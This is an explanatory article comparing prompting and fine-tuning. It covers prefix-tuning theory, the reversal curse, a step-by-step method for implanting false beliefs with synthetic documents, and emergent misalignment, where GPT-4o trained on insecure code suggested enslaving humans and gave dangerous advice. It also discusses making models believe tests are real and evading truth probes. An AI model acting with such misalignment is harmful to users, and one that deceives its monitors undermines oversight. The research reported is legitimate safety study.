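# Fine-tuning and prompting as ways to change frontier AI models, and why vendors restrict fine-tuning

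## How prompting and fine-tuning change a model

Prompting and fine-tuning are the two main ways to change how a finished AI model behaves. Prompting changes the text the model reads, while fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on chosen data. Anyone with an account can prompt ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Fine-tuning requires access to a model's weights, the numbers set during training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of these three models, which are therefore called closed. A company with a closed model can still offer a fine-tuning service, where the customer supplies the data and the company runs the training and keeps the resulting model on its own machines. OpenAI is now closing its service. By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it themselves.

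How much restricting fine-tuning matters depends on what training can do that prompting cannot. If prompts could produce every behaviour that training can, withholding fine-tuning would deprive customers only of a convenience and add little safety.

### What stays fixed

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, it picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Most of the computation is multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of numbers, whose entries are called weights. A large model has many billions of weights. During training, a program measures how badly the model predicts each next token and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

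After training, a model's weights are the same for every user, and nothing a user types changes them. The intermediate results that the model computes from the input text differ between requests. A model with weights $\theta$ gives an answer $y$ to an input $x$ with probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$. Prompting changes $x$, and fine-tuning changes $\theta$.

### Changing the input

A prompt includes more than the question a user types. Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, counts the system text (standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message), templates, examples and retrieval logic as parts of one artifact. Instructions, such as "answer in French" or "never quote a price", are the simplest part. Examples give the model a pattern to follow. If a developer pastes in twenty customer emails, each with its correct category, and then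 one without a category, the model will usually supply the missing category. This is called in-context learning, and it lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt.

Retrieval supplies facts to a model through its prompt. Software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and inserts them into the prompt. The model can then answer from a manual written after its training ended, and people can update the answer by editing the manual.

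A drawback of prompting is that the model has to process the whole prompt on each request. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) point out in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* that prompting takes time and memory at every use and is limited by the context window, the most text a model can take in at once, whereas a change to the weights adds no time or memory per use. Caching reduces the repeated processing. In the usual design, the intermediate results for a token don't depend on the tokens after it, so the results for a fifty-page manual at the top of a prompt are the same whatever question follows. A vendor can store and reuse those results, which makes long prompts cheaper and faster but doesn't change the model. The saving covers only text that is identical from the first token onward, which is why developers put fixed material first and the user's question last.

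How well a prompt works also depends on weights that somebody else controls. Dingler cites researchers who gave the same task to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The March version got 84% right and the June version got 51%.

### Changing the weights

Supervised fine-tuning starts from pairs: an input $x$ and the output $y$ that the trainer wants. For each pair the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

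where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the wanted output and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. A token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss, and one to which it gives 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training works hardest on the tokens the model finds least likely. The method is imitation. It needs somebody to supply the right outputs, and it penalises a correct answer in different words.

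Reinforcement fine-tuning needs only a way to score answers. The model writes several answers to each input, a grader scores them (by running code against tests, say, or by comparing a number with the known solution), and training makes the high scorers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

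Here $r$ is the score, $p_0$ is the original model, and the KL term measures how far the new model's answers have drifted from what the original would have written, with zero meaning that the two agree. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily drift is penalized. If it is too low, the model can slide into text that scores well with the grader but is otherwise useless. Training can amplify a success that occurs once in a hundred tries, but if the model never solves the problem, all its attempts score the same and training has no basis for favoring one over another.

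Training with either objective can update every weight, which is expensive, or only a small add-on. The most popular add-on is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For example, if a weight matrix $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 weights. LoRA freezes $W$ and uses $W + BA$ in its place, where $B$ has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and 16 is called the rank. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which hold $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 16 = 131{,}072$ numbers, about 0.8% as many as $W$. The product $BA$ is the same size as $W$, so adding it can change every entry, though not each one independently.

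Adapters make a hosted service practical because the vendor can keep one copy of the original model loaded for everybody and add a customer's small $A$ and $B$ matrices when that customer's request arrives. If every customer's fine-tuned model were a full copy, the vendor would have to store each copy and load it onto expensive chips whenever that customer sent a request. Adapters also need less memory to train, and removing one restores the original model exactly.

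### Three meanings of "new behaviour"

People who report that fine-tuning gave a model a new behaviour can mean different things. The model may already have had the ability but not shown it, in which case the training was elicitation. It may have shown the ability only some of the time before training and nearly always afterwards. Or it may have been unable to do the task under any prompt until it was fine-tuned.

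Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, built toy models in which these cases differ. They used prefix-tuning, a stronger relative of prompting that Li and Liang (2021) introduced in *Prefix-Tuning*. A text prompt enters the model as a series of vectors, one for each token, so it can use only vectors that belong to real tokens. In a soft prompt, training can choose any vectors. Prefix-tuning goes further and places trained vectors in front of the input at every layer. Every text prompt has an equivalent prefix, so a prompt can't do anything that a prefix can't.

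One toy model had learned four tasks on lists of digits: sort ascending, sort descending, add one, and add two. Its training data didn't indicate which task to do, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. A prefix one vector long raised accuracy to between 90% and 98% on whichever task the experimenters chose. This is elicitation, because the model could already do all four tasks and lacked only a signal to select one. From the outside, elicitation looks the same as an improvement in reliability, but the two fix different causes of failure. Another toy model, which had learned only to sort ascending, got 91% of lists right. There was no ambiguity about its task, so correcting the other 9% would be an improvement in reliability.

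In the third case, full fine-tuning taught the ascending sorter to sort descending with 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning got 0%. In a harder test, models already trained on the four tasks had to replace each number in a list with how often it occurs, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. A LoRA adapter reached 92%, while a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters reached 0%.

Combinations of learned tasks fall between old and new. With a prefix, a larger model that had learned the same four tasks reached 93% accuracy on "sort ascending, then add one", a combination it had never seen. Whether that counts as a new task is partly a matter of taste, since the model had already learned the parts. Much of what people ask of a large model is probably a combination like this, which makes the boundary between old and new tasks hard to find outside toy experiments.

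### Can some prompt do whatever training can?

A failed attempt to train a prefix does not prove that no prefix exists. For that one has to look at the mechanism. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, tokens influence one another through attention. For each position $i$ the model divides a total share of 1 among the positions it can draw on, giving $A_{ij}$ to position $j$, and adds up the contents in those proportions: $t_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$. The weights determine the shares, so fine-tuning can rearrange them freely. A prefix vector $s$ merely joins the queue. If it receives a share $\alpha_i$, then

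$$A'_{ij} = (1-\alpha_i)\,A_{ij}, \qquad t'_i = \alpha_i W_V s + (1-\alpha_i)\,t_i$$

Suppose three words of the user's text receive 60%, 30% and 10% of the attention, and a prefix then takes half of the total. The words now receive 30%, 15% and 5%, in the same ratio as before. The prefix's only other effect is to shift the output in the direction $W_V s$, which does not depend on the text. Petrov and colleagues saw the consequence in the model that sorts in ascending order, which attends first to the smallest numbers. Sorting in descending order requires attending first to the largest, and no prefix could reverse the model's order of attention.

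The algebra covers only one layer. The push changes what the next layer receives, so it can change that layer's attention, though in a more restricted way than fine-tuning can. Researchers dispute how much this restriction matters in real models. In experiments reported in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025), prefixes considerably changed the attention patterns of large language models, but prefix-tuning still performed badly. This suggests that rigid attention is not the main reason it falls short. Petrov and colleagues had already softened their claim that soft prompts and prefixes are "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, which appeared in the abstract of a workshop version, Petrov et al. (2023). The revised abstract replaces "strictly" with "potentially".

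Then the same three authors proved what looks like the opposite. Petrov (2025), in the thesis *Universal In-context Approximation*, recounts looking for two functions that no single transformer could compute under different prompts, failing, and trying to prove the reverse instead. The result was that a single attention head with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function on a sphere, to any precision, if it gets the right prefix. In the proof, by Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, the prefix serves as a lookup table. Each entry holds a location $p_k$ and the value $f(p_k)$ that the target function takes there, and the head computes

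$$h(x) = \frac{\sum_k e^{\lambda \langle x, p_k\rangle} f(p_k)}{\sum_k e^{\lambda \langle x, p_k\rangle}}$$

This is an average of the stored values, weighted towards the entries closest to $x$. A larger $\lambda$ strengthens this weighting, and more entries make the table finer. For functions that map whole sequences to sequences, a transformer with two more attention layers than the sequence has elements is enough.

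The two theorems are compatible. The earlier one shows that, in any given model, a prefix cannot change how the user's tokens divide attention among themselves. The later one shows that some set of weights exists for which this limit does not matter. With those hand-written weights, the model uses the input to look things up in the prefix, and the prefix fully determines what it finds. The ascending sorter has no such lookup mechanism, and a prefix cannot add one.

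Adding a prefix can make a single attention head compute functions that no retraining of that head could produce. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues this using inputs one token long. A head with only one token to attend to gives it all of its attention, so its output is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, whatever the weights. With a prefix, the head divides its attention in proportions that depend on the input, so it can compute nonlinear functions. This does not carry over to whole models, because full fine-tuning changes much more than one head.

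The universal prefix can be extremely long. In the proof, the bound on its length grows as $\epsilon^{-(10+14m+4m^2)}$ for error $\epsilon$ on a sphere of dimension $m$. At $m=8$, the smallest case the theorem covers, halving the error multiplies the bound by $2^{378}$, a number with 114 digits. The usual rate for training the weights is $\epsilon^{-m}$, so halving the error multiplies it by 256. Petrov and colleagues say their bound may be far from tight. They also thought it highly unlikely that training on real data would produce the weights that their construction for sequences requires. Special weights may matter less than that suggests, since Hsu and Lai proved in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) that soft prompts can make even a one-layer attention network with random weights approximate a wide class of functions. Petrov acknowledges that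 it is still unknown whether models trained on internet text have the universal property.

Most customers of a closed model can send only text, so they cannot use soft prompts. *Ask, and it shall be given* constructs one finite transformer that can compute any computable function, given the right text prompt, but this transformer was also built specifically for the proof. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved several limits for text prompts. A prompt much shorter than the answer loses influence as the answer goes on, and a much longer one outweighs the question, so the model tends to give the same answer to different questions of equal length that end in the same token. These results describe extremes and do not tell a user of a particular model how long is too long. Finding the best text prompt or the best weights is NP-hard, meaning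 that no known method does it efficiently in every case. However, training can improve weights gradually through tiny changes, while text changes a whole token at a time.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, shows more clearly what a prompt cannot do to a trained model. It treats a prompt as evidence that narrows the range of tasks the model learned to expect in training. The researchers trained small networks to predict flips of coins whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, then tried to specialise them. For a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, a soft prompt of six vectors made the predictions optimal. For a coin equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% probability of heads, no soft prompt did, not even one of 25 vectors, because evidence about a coin narrows the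 possibilities to a single probability and cannot leave two separate ones. Full fine-tuning made the predictions optimal in this case too, as did LoRA on the transformer.

Training can do some things that prompting cannot, at least in small models. But prompting can still be the better tool for a given job, and theorists cannot always tell in advance where prompts will fail. In 2023 Petrov and colleagues expected that examples in a prompt would not get a model to translate into a language it had never seen. Petrov later reported that commercial models had come close to human performance on Kalamang, a language with a single grammar book, after reading parts of that book in the prompt. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the translated example sentences rather than the grammar. Prompting can also work much better than training when a model has to use a single new text. Zhang and colleagues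 tested a small Llama model on questions about a passage. It answered 87.7% correctly with the passage in the prompt, and 47.3% after one training step on the passage instead. A special round of preparation for learning from such steps raised the latter score to 72.0%.

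## Teaching a model rules and facts

Three sets of experiments compare prompting with fine-tuning as ways to teach a model something new, and the better method differed among them. Fine-tuning taught the grammar of an invented language better than examples in a prompt did. Prompting worked better when the model had to reverse a fact to answer a question, such as inferring "B is A" from "A is B". Fine-tuning worked much better for teaching a false fact that the model would defend in an argument.

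### The grammar of an invented language

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, reviewed earlier comparisons of the two methods and found that their results conflicted, often because the set-up favoured one method. Some researchers had given one method more examples or a larger model, and others had stopped fine-tuning after a single pass through the data. Public test sets are also a problem because a model may have seen the answers during its original training.

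Ghosh and colleagues avoided this by using formal languages, which are sets of meaningless strings that follow exact rules. One of their languages uses the digits 1 to 9 as its alphabet. The digits come in three kinds of block: 31 or 123, 65 or 645, and 87 or 987. Higher-level rules put the blocks in order, with two equally likely options at each step. A legal group might be 31, 87, 65. A whole string joins 15 or 24 blocks, so it has 30 to 72 digits.

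No model starts with an advantage in a language like this. A program can check exactly whether a string is legal, which nobody can do for English. The prompt contains only example strings and separators, so the result can't depend on how well somebody worded an instruction. Fine-tuning and prompting used the same strings. The researchers took the best result from 50 passes through the data for fine-tuning, and the best number of repetitions of the examples for prompting. They did not equalise the amount of computation.

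Scoring was the hardest part to make fair. The obvious measure is the loss on new legal strings, meaning how improbable the model finds them. But a fine-tuned model has different weights and a prompted model has a different input, so a lower loss for one of them doesn't show that it knows the grammar better. The loss also falls on illegal strings that resemble legal ones. Ghosh and colleagues therefore made illegal strings by adding, deleting or replacing a single digit in legal ones, and checked whether the model could tell the two apart. If $\ell$ is the loss, $s$ a random legal string and $s'$ a random illegal one, the score is

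$$\mathrm{AUC} = P\big(\ell(s) < \ell(s')\big)$$

A model that has learned nothing scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Because each model is only compared with itself, the score means the same thing for both methods.

The researchers tested 18 small open-weight models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on enough strings (512, for example), every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the average score was 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral families, 0.69 for Gemma and 0.59 for Llama 3. These scores aren't directly comparable with the fine-tuning scores, because 32 strings were the most that fitted into every model's context window. But with equal numbers of strings, fine-tuning still scored higher in most models of around 7 billion parameters, and its lead grew with the number of strings. Prompting scored nearly as high in three of them: Qwen-2.5-7B,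 Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

A longer prompt would not have solved the weaker models' problem. Ghosh and colleagues put up to 1,536 strings, about 77,000 tokens, in the prompts of models with long context windows. Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B stopped improving as the prompt grew, and their loss rose again near the limit of the window.

Prompting was also sensitive to the choice of symbols. When the researchers kept the grammar but replaced the digits with tokens that rarely appear in training data, prompting gave its worst results, while fine-tuning remained effective. Prompting relies on what the model has already learned about the tokens, which in this case was very little, whereas fine-tuning can adjust the weights that process them.

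All of these results concern new strings from the grammar the model had studied. To test strings from other grammars, the researchers changed the original one rule at a time, for instance by writing 132 in place of 123, to make five languages, each further from the original than the last. A model that had learned only the original then had to tell legal from illegal strings in each new language. Fine-tuning lost its advantage on this test, and the two methods scored about equally. Both did well only on the language with one changed rule.

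It's unclear how far this tie extends. On MNLI, a public set of English sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other, fine-tuning scored higher even on kinds of text missing from the training examples. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to the test set, which doesn't clearly separate familiar from unfamiliar text, but the tie could equally be specific to formal languages. They also recommend prompting for unfamiliar material because it leaves a model's general abilities intact. That is sensible advice, but the equal scores are not evidence for it.

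A bigger worry is that a much larger model might close the gap with prompting alone. Ghosh and colleagues expect larger models to improve at both methods, leaving fine-tuning in the lead. But the fine-tuned models had already passed 0.99 and had almost no room to improve, while the prompted ones had plenty.

### Facts asked backwards

A fact can be harder to teach than a grammar, because people expect a learner to use it in ways that nobody demonstrated. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) gives a well-known example. A model trained on the fact that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer often cannot say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Berglund and colleagues documented this failure to learn "B is A" from "A is B" and named it the reversal curse.

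That slogan needs some care, because reversing a true statement can make it false, as when "every dog is a mammal" becomes "every mammal is a dog." *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the test more exactly. A model trained on $A\,R\,B$ must predict $A$ from $B$ under the inverse relation, $B\,R^{-1}A$. For example, a model trained on "glons are heavier than femps" should infer that femps are lighter than glons, not that femps are heavier than glons.

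In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave the same facts to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a closed model from 2024, through fine-tuning and through prompting. Most of them work at Google DeepMind. One of their datasets, created by Berglund and colleagues, describes fictional celebrities in 3,600 training examples. One example might state that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". In the test, the model gets only the description, and the researchers compare the probability it gives to "Daphne Barrington" with those it gives to three wrong names, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

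Before fine-tuning, the model scored close to chance, which shows that it did not know these people. It was right nearly every time with the whole training set in its prompt, but its accuracy was near zero after fine-tuning on the same set.

The near-zero score was below chance partly because the model was biased towards the wrong names. The training set also contained a second group of celebrities, whose names and descriptions appeared in both orders. The model had therefore been trained to write those names after a description, and in the test it always favoured them, whatever the description was.

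The loss function shows why the right name gets no help. For a sentence that puts a name $a$ before a description $b$, the loss is

$$-\log p(a) - \log p(b \mid a)$$

Training raises the probability of the description given the name. The test depends on $p(a \mid b)$, the probability of the name given the description, and that quantity appears nowhere in the loss. Bayes' rule does connect the two:

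$$p(a \mid b) = \frac{p(b \mid a)\,p(a)}{p(b)}$$

But a language model does not apply Bayes' rule to its own outputs. It computes each probability separately, from left to right, and training does not force the results to be consistent. The model doesn't have this problem when the sentence is in the prompt, because it can attend to both the name and the description, whichever came first.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also attributes reversal failures to word order, based on controlled experiments that separated the effect of order from a failure to understand inverse relations. When the training data showed facts in both directions, the gap between forward and reversed questions almost disappeared.

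This suggests a fix, which Lampinen and colleagues tried. Before fine-tuning, they prompted a model to write down what follows from the training data. In one version, the model rephrased and reversed each sentence separately. The instructions included an example that turned "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". In another version, the prompt contained the whole training set, and the model took one document at a time and inferred what followed from combining it with the rest. The researchers then added these inferences to the training data and fine-tuned as before.

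The fine-tuned model now answered the reversed questions about as well as the prompted one. But a prompted model had reversed the facts beforehand, so training only had to store the results and did not teach the model to reverse facts itself. That may be good enough for someone running a service, because the inferences are made only once, during preparation, and the model needs no long prompt afterwards.

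Prompting had a smaller advantage over plain fine-tuning on some of the other datasets, including one of a hundred comparisons between invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the invented words were the cause. When they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the prompted model's accuracy fell considerably there too, which resembles the trouble Ghosh and colleagues had with rare tokens. Prompting beat plain fine-tuning more clearly on a dataset of syllogisms (all glon are yomp, all troff are glon, therefore all troff are yomp), though plain fine-tuning did beat chance.

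Models reversed facts more easily when the facts belonged to a connected body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues took real relations among 110 categories of animals and objects, disguised them with invented words, and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. Models given plain fine-tuning got some reversals right, perhaps because other sentences supported the same conclusion. For example, a model that has read that birds include eagles may also have read that eagles have wings, which suggests that eagles are birds. Prompting still did better overall, even though the researchers could fit only an eighth of the articles into the prompt without confusing the model. Fine-tuning with added inferences often did best. No method did well on categories about which the articles stated only one fact.

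Prompting's advantage over fine-tuning depends on how well a model uses its context. In the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, prompting did worse than plain fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. The model still benefited from having inferences added to its fine-tuning data.

Lampinen and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on a rule instead of a set of facts. They invented an operation that resembles taking a derivative, in which $b^x$ becomes $x^b$ and "sin" becomes "meep", and tested whether a model could apply it to combinations of expressions that the examples had not covered. With only a few examples, prompting scored higher than fine-tuning. With more examples, fine-tuning kept improving, while prompting hardly changed. Ghosh and colleagues got similar results with their digit strings, where fine-tuning gained most from additional data.

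### Making training imitate prompting

If a model gives better answers with a prompt, a developer can train it to give those answers without the prompt. This technique is called context distillation. Lampinen and colleagues used a closely related method when they added inferences to the training data.

Zhang and colleagues tried something more ambitious. They wanted a model for which one training step on a text would have the same effect as reading it. Take a text $c$, a question $q$ about it and starting weights $\theta$. One step of size $\eta$ on the text gives

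$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(c, \theta)$$

The researchers then looked for starting weights that minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_B}(\cdot \mid c, q)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid q)\big)$$

averaged over many texts and questions. Here $\theta_B$ stands for the original weights, which stay fixed. The formula compares the original model with the text in its prompt to the new model with the text only in its weights. A further term keeps the new model from losing its general command of language. This is a form of meta-learning, in which one round of training prepares a model to learn well from later rounds.

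The test model was Llama 3.2 1B, which is very small. After the preparation, one training step on "The first person to walk on Mars is Evan Armstrong" was nearly always enough for the model to complete a reworded description with the right name. When the training sentence put the name first, so that the test reversed its order, the preparation still helped considerably, but accuracy was lower than when the description came first.

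Questions about whole passages were even harder. The 72.0% mentioned earlier came from a version that changed only a LoRA adapter in both the preparation and the later step. When both steps could change all the weights, accuracy reached only 58.6%. Zhang and colleagues think changing only the adapter helped because they had too little data to prepare all the weights well. The LoRA version was still less accurate than putting the passage in the prompt, and it needed thousands of practice texts.

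### Making a model believe a false fact

A model can answer questions about a fact without accepting it as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines which methods produce something closer to belief. "Belief" here means that the model uses a claim, sticks to it and represents it internally as it does other things it knows. Safety researchers may want a model to believe plausible falsehoods in place of dangerous knowledge, or to believe that a test situation is real.

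The researchers chose 24 false facts at four levels of difficulty. The easiest were about events after the model's training ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. The next level was false versions of events that the training data covered, followed by technical errors that only an expert would notice. The hardest were egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. In the running example, the model is taught that cakes are usually baked at 450°F instead of 350°F.

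Their main method was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented documents that all take the false fact for granted. It works as follows:

1. The researchers write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, including background and consequences.
2. A language model proposes types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, then specific ideas for each type, and writes about 40,000 documents. It also revises each one. The documents average 500 tokens, so one fact takes about 20 million tokens, which cost around $80 to generate.
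3. The researchers put the same short tag in front of every document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Training skips the tag when it calculates the loss.
4. They train a LoRA adapter on the mixture to predict the next token, as in a model's original training.

The tag and the web pages keep the model from mentioning the implanted topic in conversations that have little to do with it. The model learns to associate the large number of cake articles with the tag, but it still learns what the articles state.

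Slocum and colleagues compared this with prompting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. They also tried editing the weights directly with AlphaEdit. This method treats part of the network as a lookup table, finds the entry for a subject, such as the best temperature for baking a cake, and changes the value stored there. Each edit handles one short statement, so the researchers had to break every story into many edits.

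Most of the tests used Llama 3.3 70B, with one fact implanted at a time. The results were as follows.

| Test | Best prompt | Direct editing | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the fact in a practical task | Yes, except egregious facts | Mostly no | Yes, except egregious facts |
| Uses it when reasoning about consequences or making rough estimates | Mostly yes | Mostly no | Mostly yes |
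| Keeps it after a warning that recent training was false | Belief drops sharply | Mostly no | Belief drops slightly |
| Keeps it when asked to find errors in a text that states it | Mostly no | Mostly no | Yes, except the least plausible facts |
| Keeps it through a four-turn debate | Often gives in | Mostly no | Usually yes |
| Looks true to an ordinary truth probe | Yes, except the most egregious facts | Mostly no | Yes, except the most egregious facts |
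| Escapes a stricter probe (8-billion-parameter model) | No | No | Only the most plausible facts |

The prompted model did about as well as the document-trained model on practical tasks, such as writing software for a smart oven, and on indirect reasoning. The indirect reasoning questions covered safety rules in commercial kitchens and a bakery's equipment budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. So the prompt was enough for the model to work out the consequences of a fact, much as Lampinen and colleagues found.

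In the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 spent four turns pointing out contradictions. The prompted model often gave in, while the model trained on documents often argued back and cited supporting details from the invented world. Longer reasoning also did little to make a model reject the false facts. In a separate experiment with six of the facts, Qwen3-32B reasoned for up to 1,200 tokens about whether its knowledge was reliable, and it changed sides during that reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer.

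The prompted model may drop the claim for reasons other than a failure to learn it. A claim in a prompt is text that somebody wrote, so the model can weigh it against what it learned in training and against later messages. If a later message tells the model to rely on common sense, dropping the claim is reasonable. A claim trained into the weights has no visible source for the model to discount.

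Training on documents did not reliably make a model treat egregiously false facts as true. The model that had learned an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when researchers asked it to find the error in a text about gravity, it pointed to that law.

The last two rows of the table concern the model's internal state. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a network while the model processes a statement. Slocum and colleagues trained one on ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the implanted claims. Both prompting and training on documents made the false claim look true and the real fact look false. On this measure, prompting had as large an effect as training.

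The researchers also trained a stricter probe directly on implanted facts, to find anything that separated the false ones from true ones. They used Llama 3.1 8B, so the result comes from a small model. The probe detected most implanted falsehoods. It missed all the false events from after the training cutoff and three of the five from before it, but only when the model had learned them from documents. Detecting a falsehood doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probe may have picked up some quirk of the invented documents, which, for example, contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

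Belief typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and egregious facts needed more. A model trained on paraphrases of the original description instead of varied documents answered direct questions nearly as well, but was much worse at applying the fact elsewhere.

Labelling training documents as false did surprisingly little to stop a model from believing them. Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every document that it was synthetic and meant to instil a false belief, and the model could easily recognise such a document as false when asked. Training on 40,000 of them still implanted the plausible facts, and the warnings weakened belief only in the egregious ones. When the model was trained on conversations that instructed it to pretend the fact was true, it did not come to believe the fact at all. Apparently it learned to play a part, and stopped when the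 instructions were removed.

"Belief" may be too strong a word for what training on synthetic documents produces. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that the model may still be role-playing, or may hold the belief only in some contexts, and that checking this is as hard as finding out what any model believes. The method's effect also varies with the subject. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, invented documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's attitude when questions addressed those subjects directly, but not its behaviour on related tasks. Those documents aimed to change opinions, and a new opinion about farming may guide a model's actions less than a new fact about oven temperature does.

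### Why the results differ

The amount of data explains part of the disagreement, because fine-tuning needs repetition and so works better in some of the three settings than in others. The digit-string experiments compare a few dozen strings in a prompt with up to 1,024 in training, and fine-tuning does better with more strings. The reversal data has only a small number of similar sentences about each celebrity. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents to teach a single fact, far more than fits in a prompt.

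The content of the extra data also matters. Plain fine-tuning could not reverse a fact about a celebrity, yet fine-tuning on documents led a model to apply a baking temperature to kitchen safety. This is probably because the documents already contained many of the inferences. The model that wrote them had the whole false world described in its prompt, and it spelled out consequences from many angles and in many word orders. Lampinen and colleagues used essentially the same repair on a far smaller scale. In both methods, a prompted model draws the inferences and training stores them.

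The researchers also had different standards for what counts as learning. Ghosh and colleagues required a model to notice one wrong digit in a string of up to 72, which tests precise knowledge of a pattern. Lampinen and colleagues required an inference that the training data never stated. Only Slocum and colleagues required the model to keep what it had learned when challenged. A prompted model can reverse a fact perfectly and abandon it two messages later, so passing one of these tests is consistent with failing another.

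A recent attempt to get the effects of document training from a prompt shows how much depends on the standard. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, placing a short statement of each fact in a marked part of the prompt before its document. They hoped the model would then treat any new statement in that position as its own knowledge, which would avoid a separate training run for every fact. This reversed the approach of Zhang and colleagues, who had tried to make training work like a prompt.

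Sutradhar and Roger counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned that the fact came from the prompt. By this standard, Qwen3-8B believed new facts 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 other facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The starting figure is low partly because the standard excludes answers that name the prompt as the source, even though citing a source is good behavior by most standards. In a smaller experiment, the original model went along with the fact in 30% of its answers, but did so without naming the source in only 8%. When a user pushed back over several turns, the model trained on other facts did better than an ordinarily prompted model but worse than one trained on documents about that one fact. These results, too, come mainly from a small model.

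Model size may not affect all of these comparisons in the same way. Prompting has the most to gain from larger models, since it requires skill at using context, which the smaller Gemini model lacked on some tests. But when Slocum and colleagues repeated their training on models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger models believed the false facts at least as firmly as the smaller ones. GPT-4.1, a closed model that they could fine-tune only on conversations, not documents, was among the most convinced.

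## Narrow training that changes a model's character

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change how a model behaves almost everywhere, though Slocum and colleagues tried to keep their change to a single belief from spreading to other topics. In 2025, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. They named this emergent misalignment. Examples in a prompt have a similar effect on some models. Models have also picked up traits from data that seems unconnected to those traits, but so far only through training.

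### Insecure code

Betley, Tan and colleagues described the experiment in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of which later appeared in *Nature*. Their training set has 6,000 requests for help with Python, each followed by code with a security hole. The user never asks for insecure code, and the assistant never mentions the hole. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on this data through OpenAI's service and trained open-weight models themselves.

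The researchers first noticed a problem when they asked the fine-tuned model about itself. It rated its own alignment, roughly how well its behaviour fits human values, at 40 out of 100, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). When they asked for its opinion of humans, or what to do when bored, its answers included enslaving humans, taking expired medication and killing one's husband. It still refused to give them a recipe for napalm, so the training had not simply removed its refusals, as some other fine-tuning does.

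Betley and colleagues measured this with eight open-ended questions that are easy to answer harmlessly, such as how to make a quick buck or which historical figures to invite to dinner. A second model graded the answers. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did.

They also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset made the model misaligned on the eight questions. Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference came from the intention the code implies. Someone who slips a security hole into a stranger's program probably means harm, unlike someone who writes one for a teacher.

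In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment on four models. They trained GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, and two Qwen models through Tinker, a service for training open-weight models. GPT-4o graded 30 answers to each of the eight questions on a scale from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

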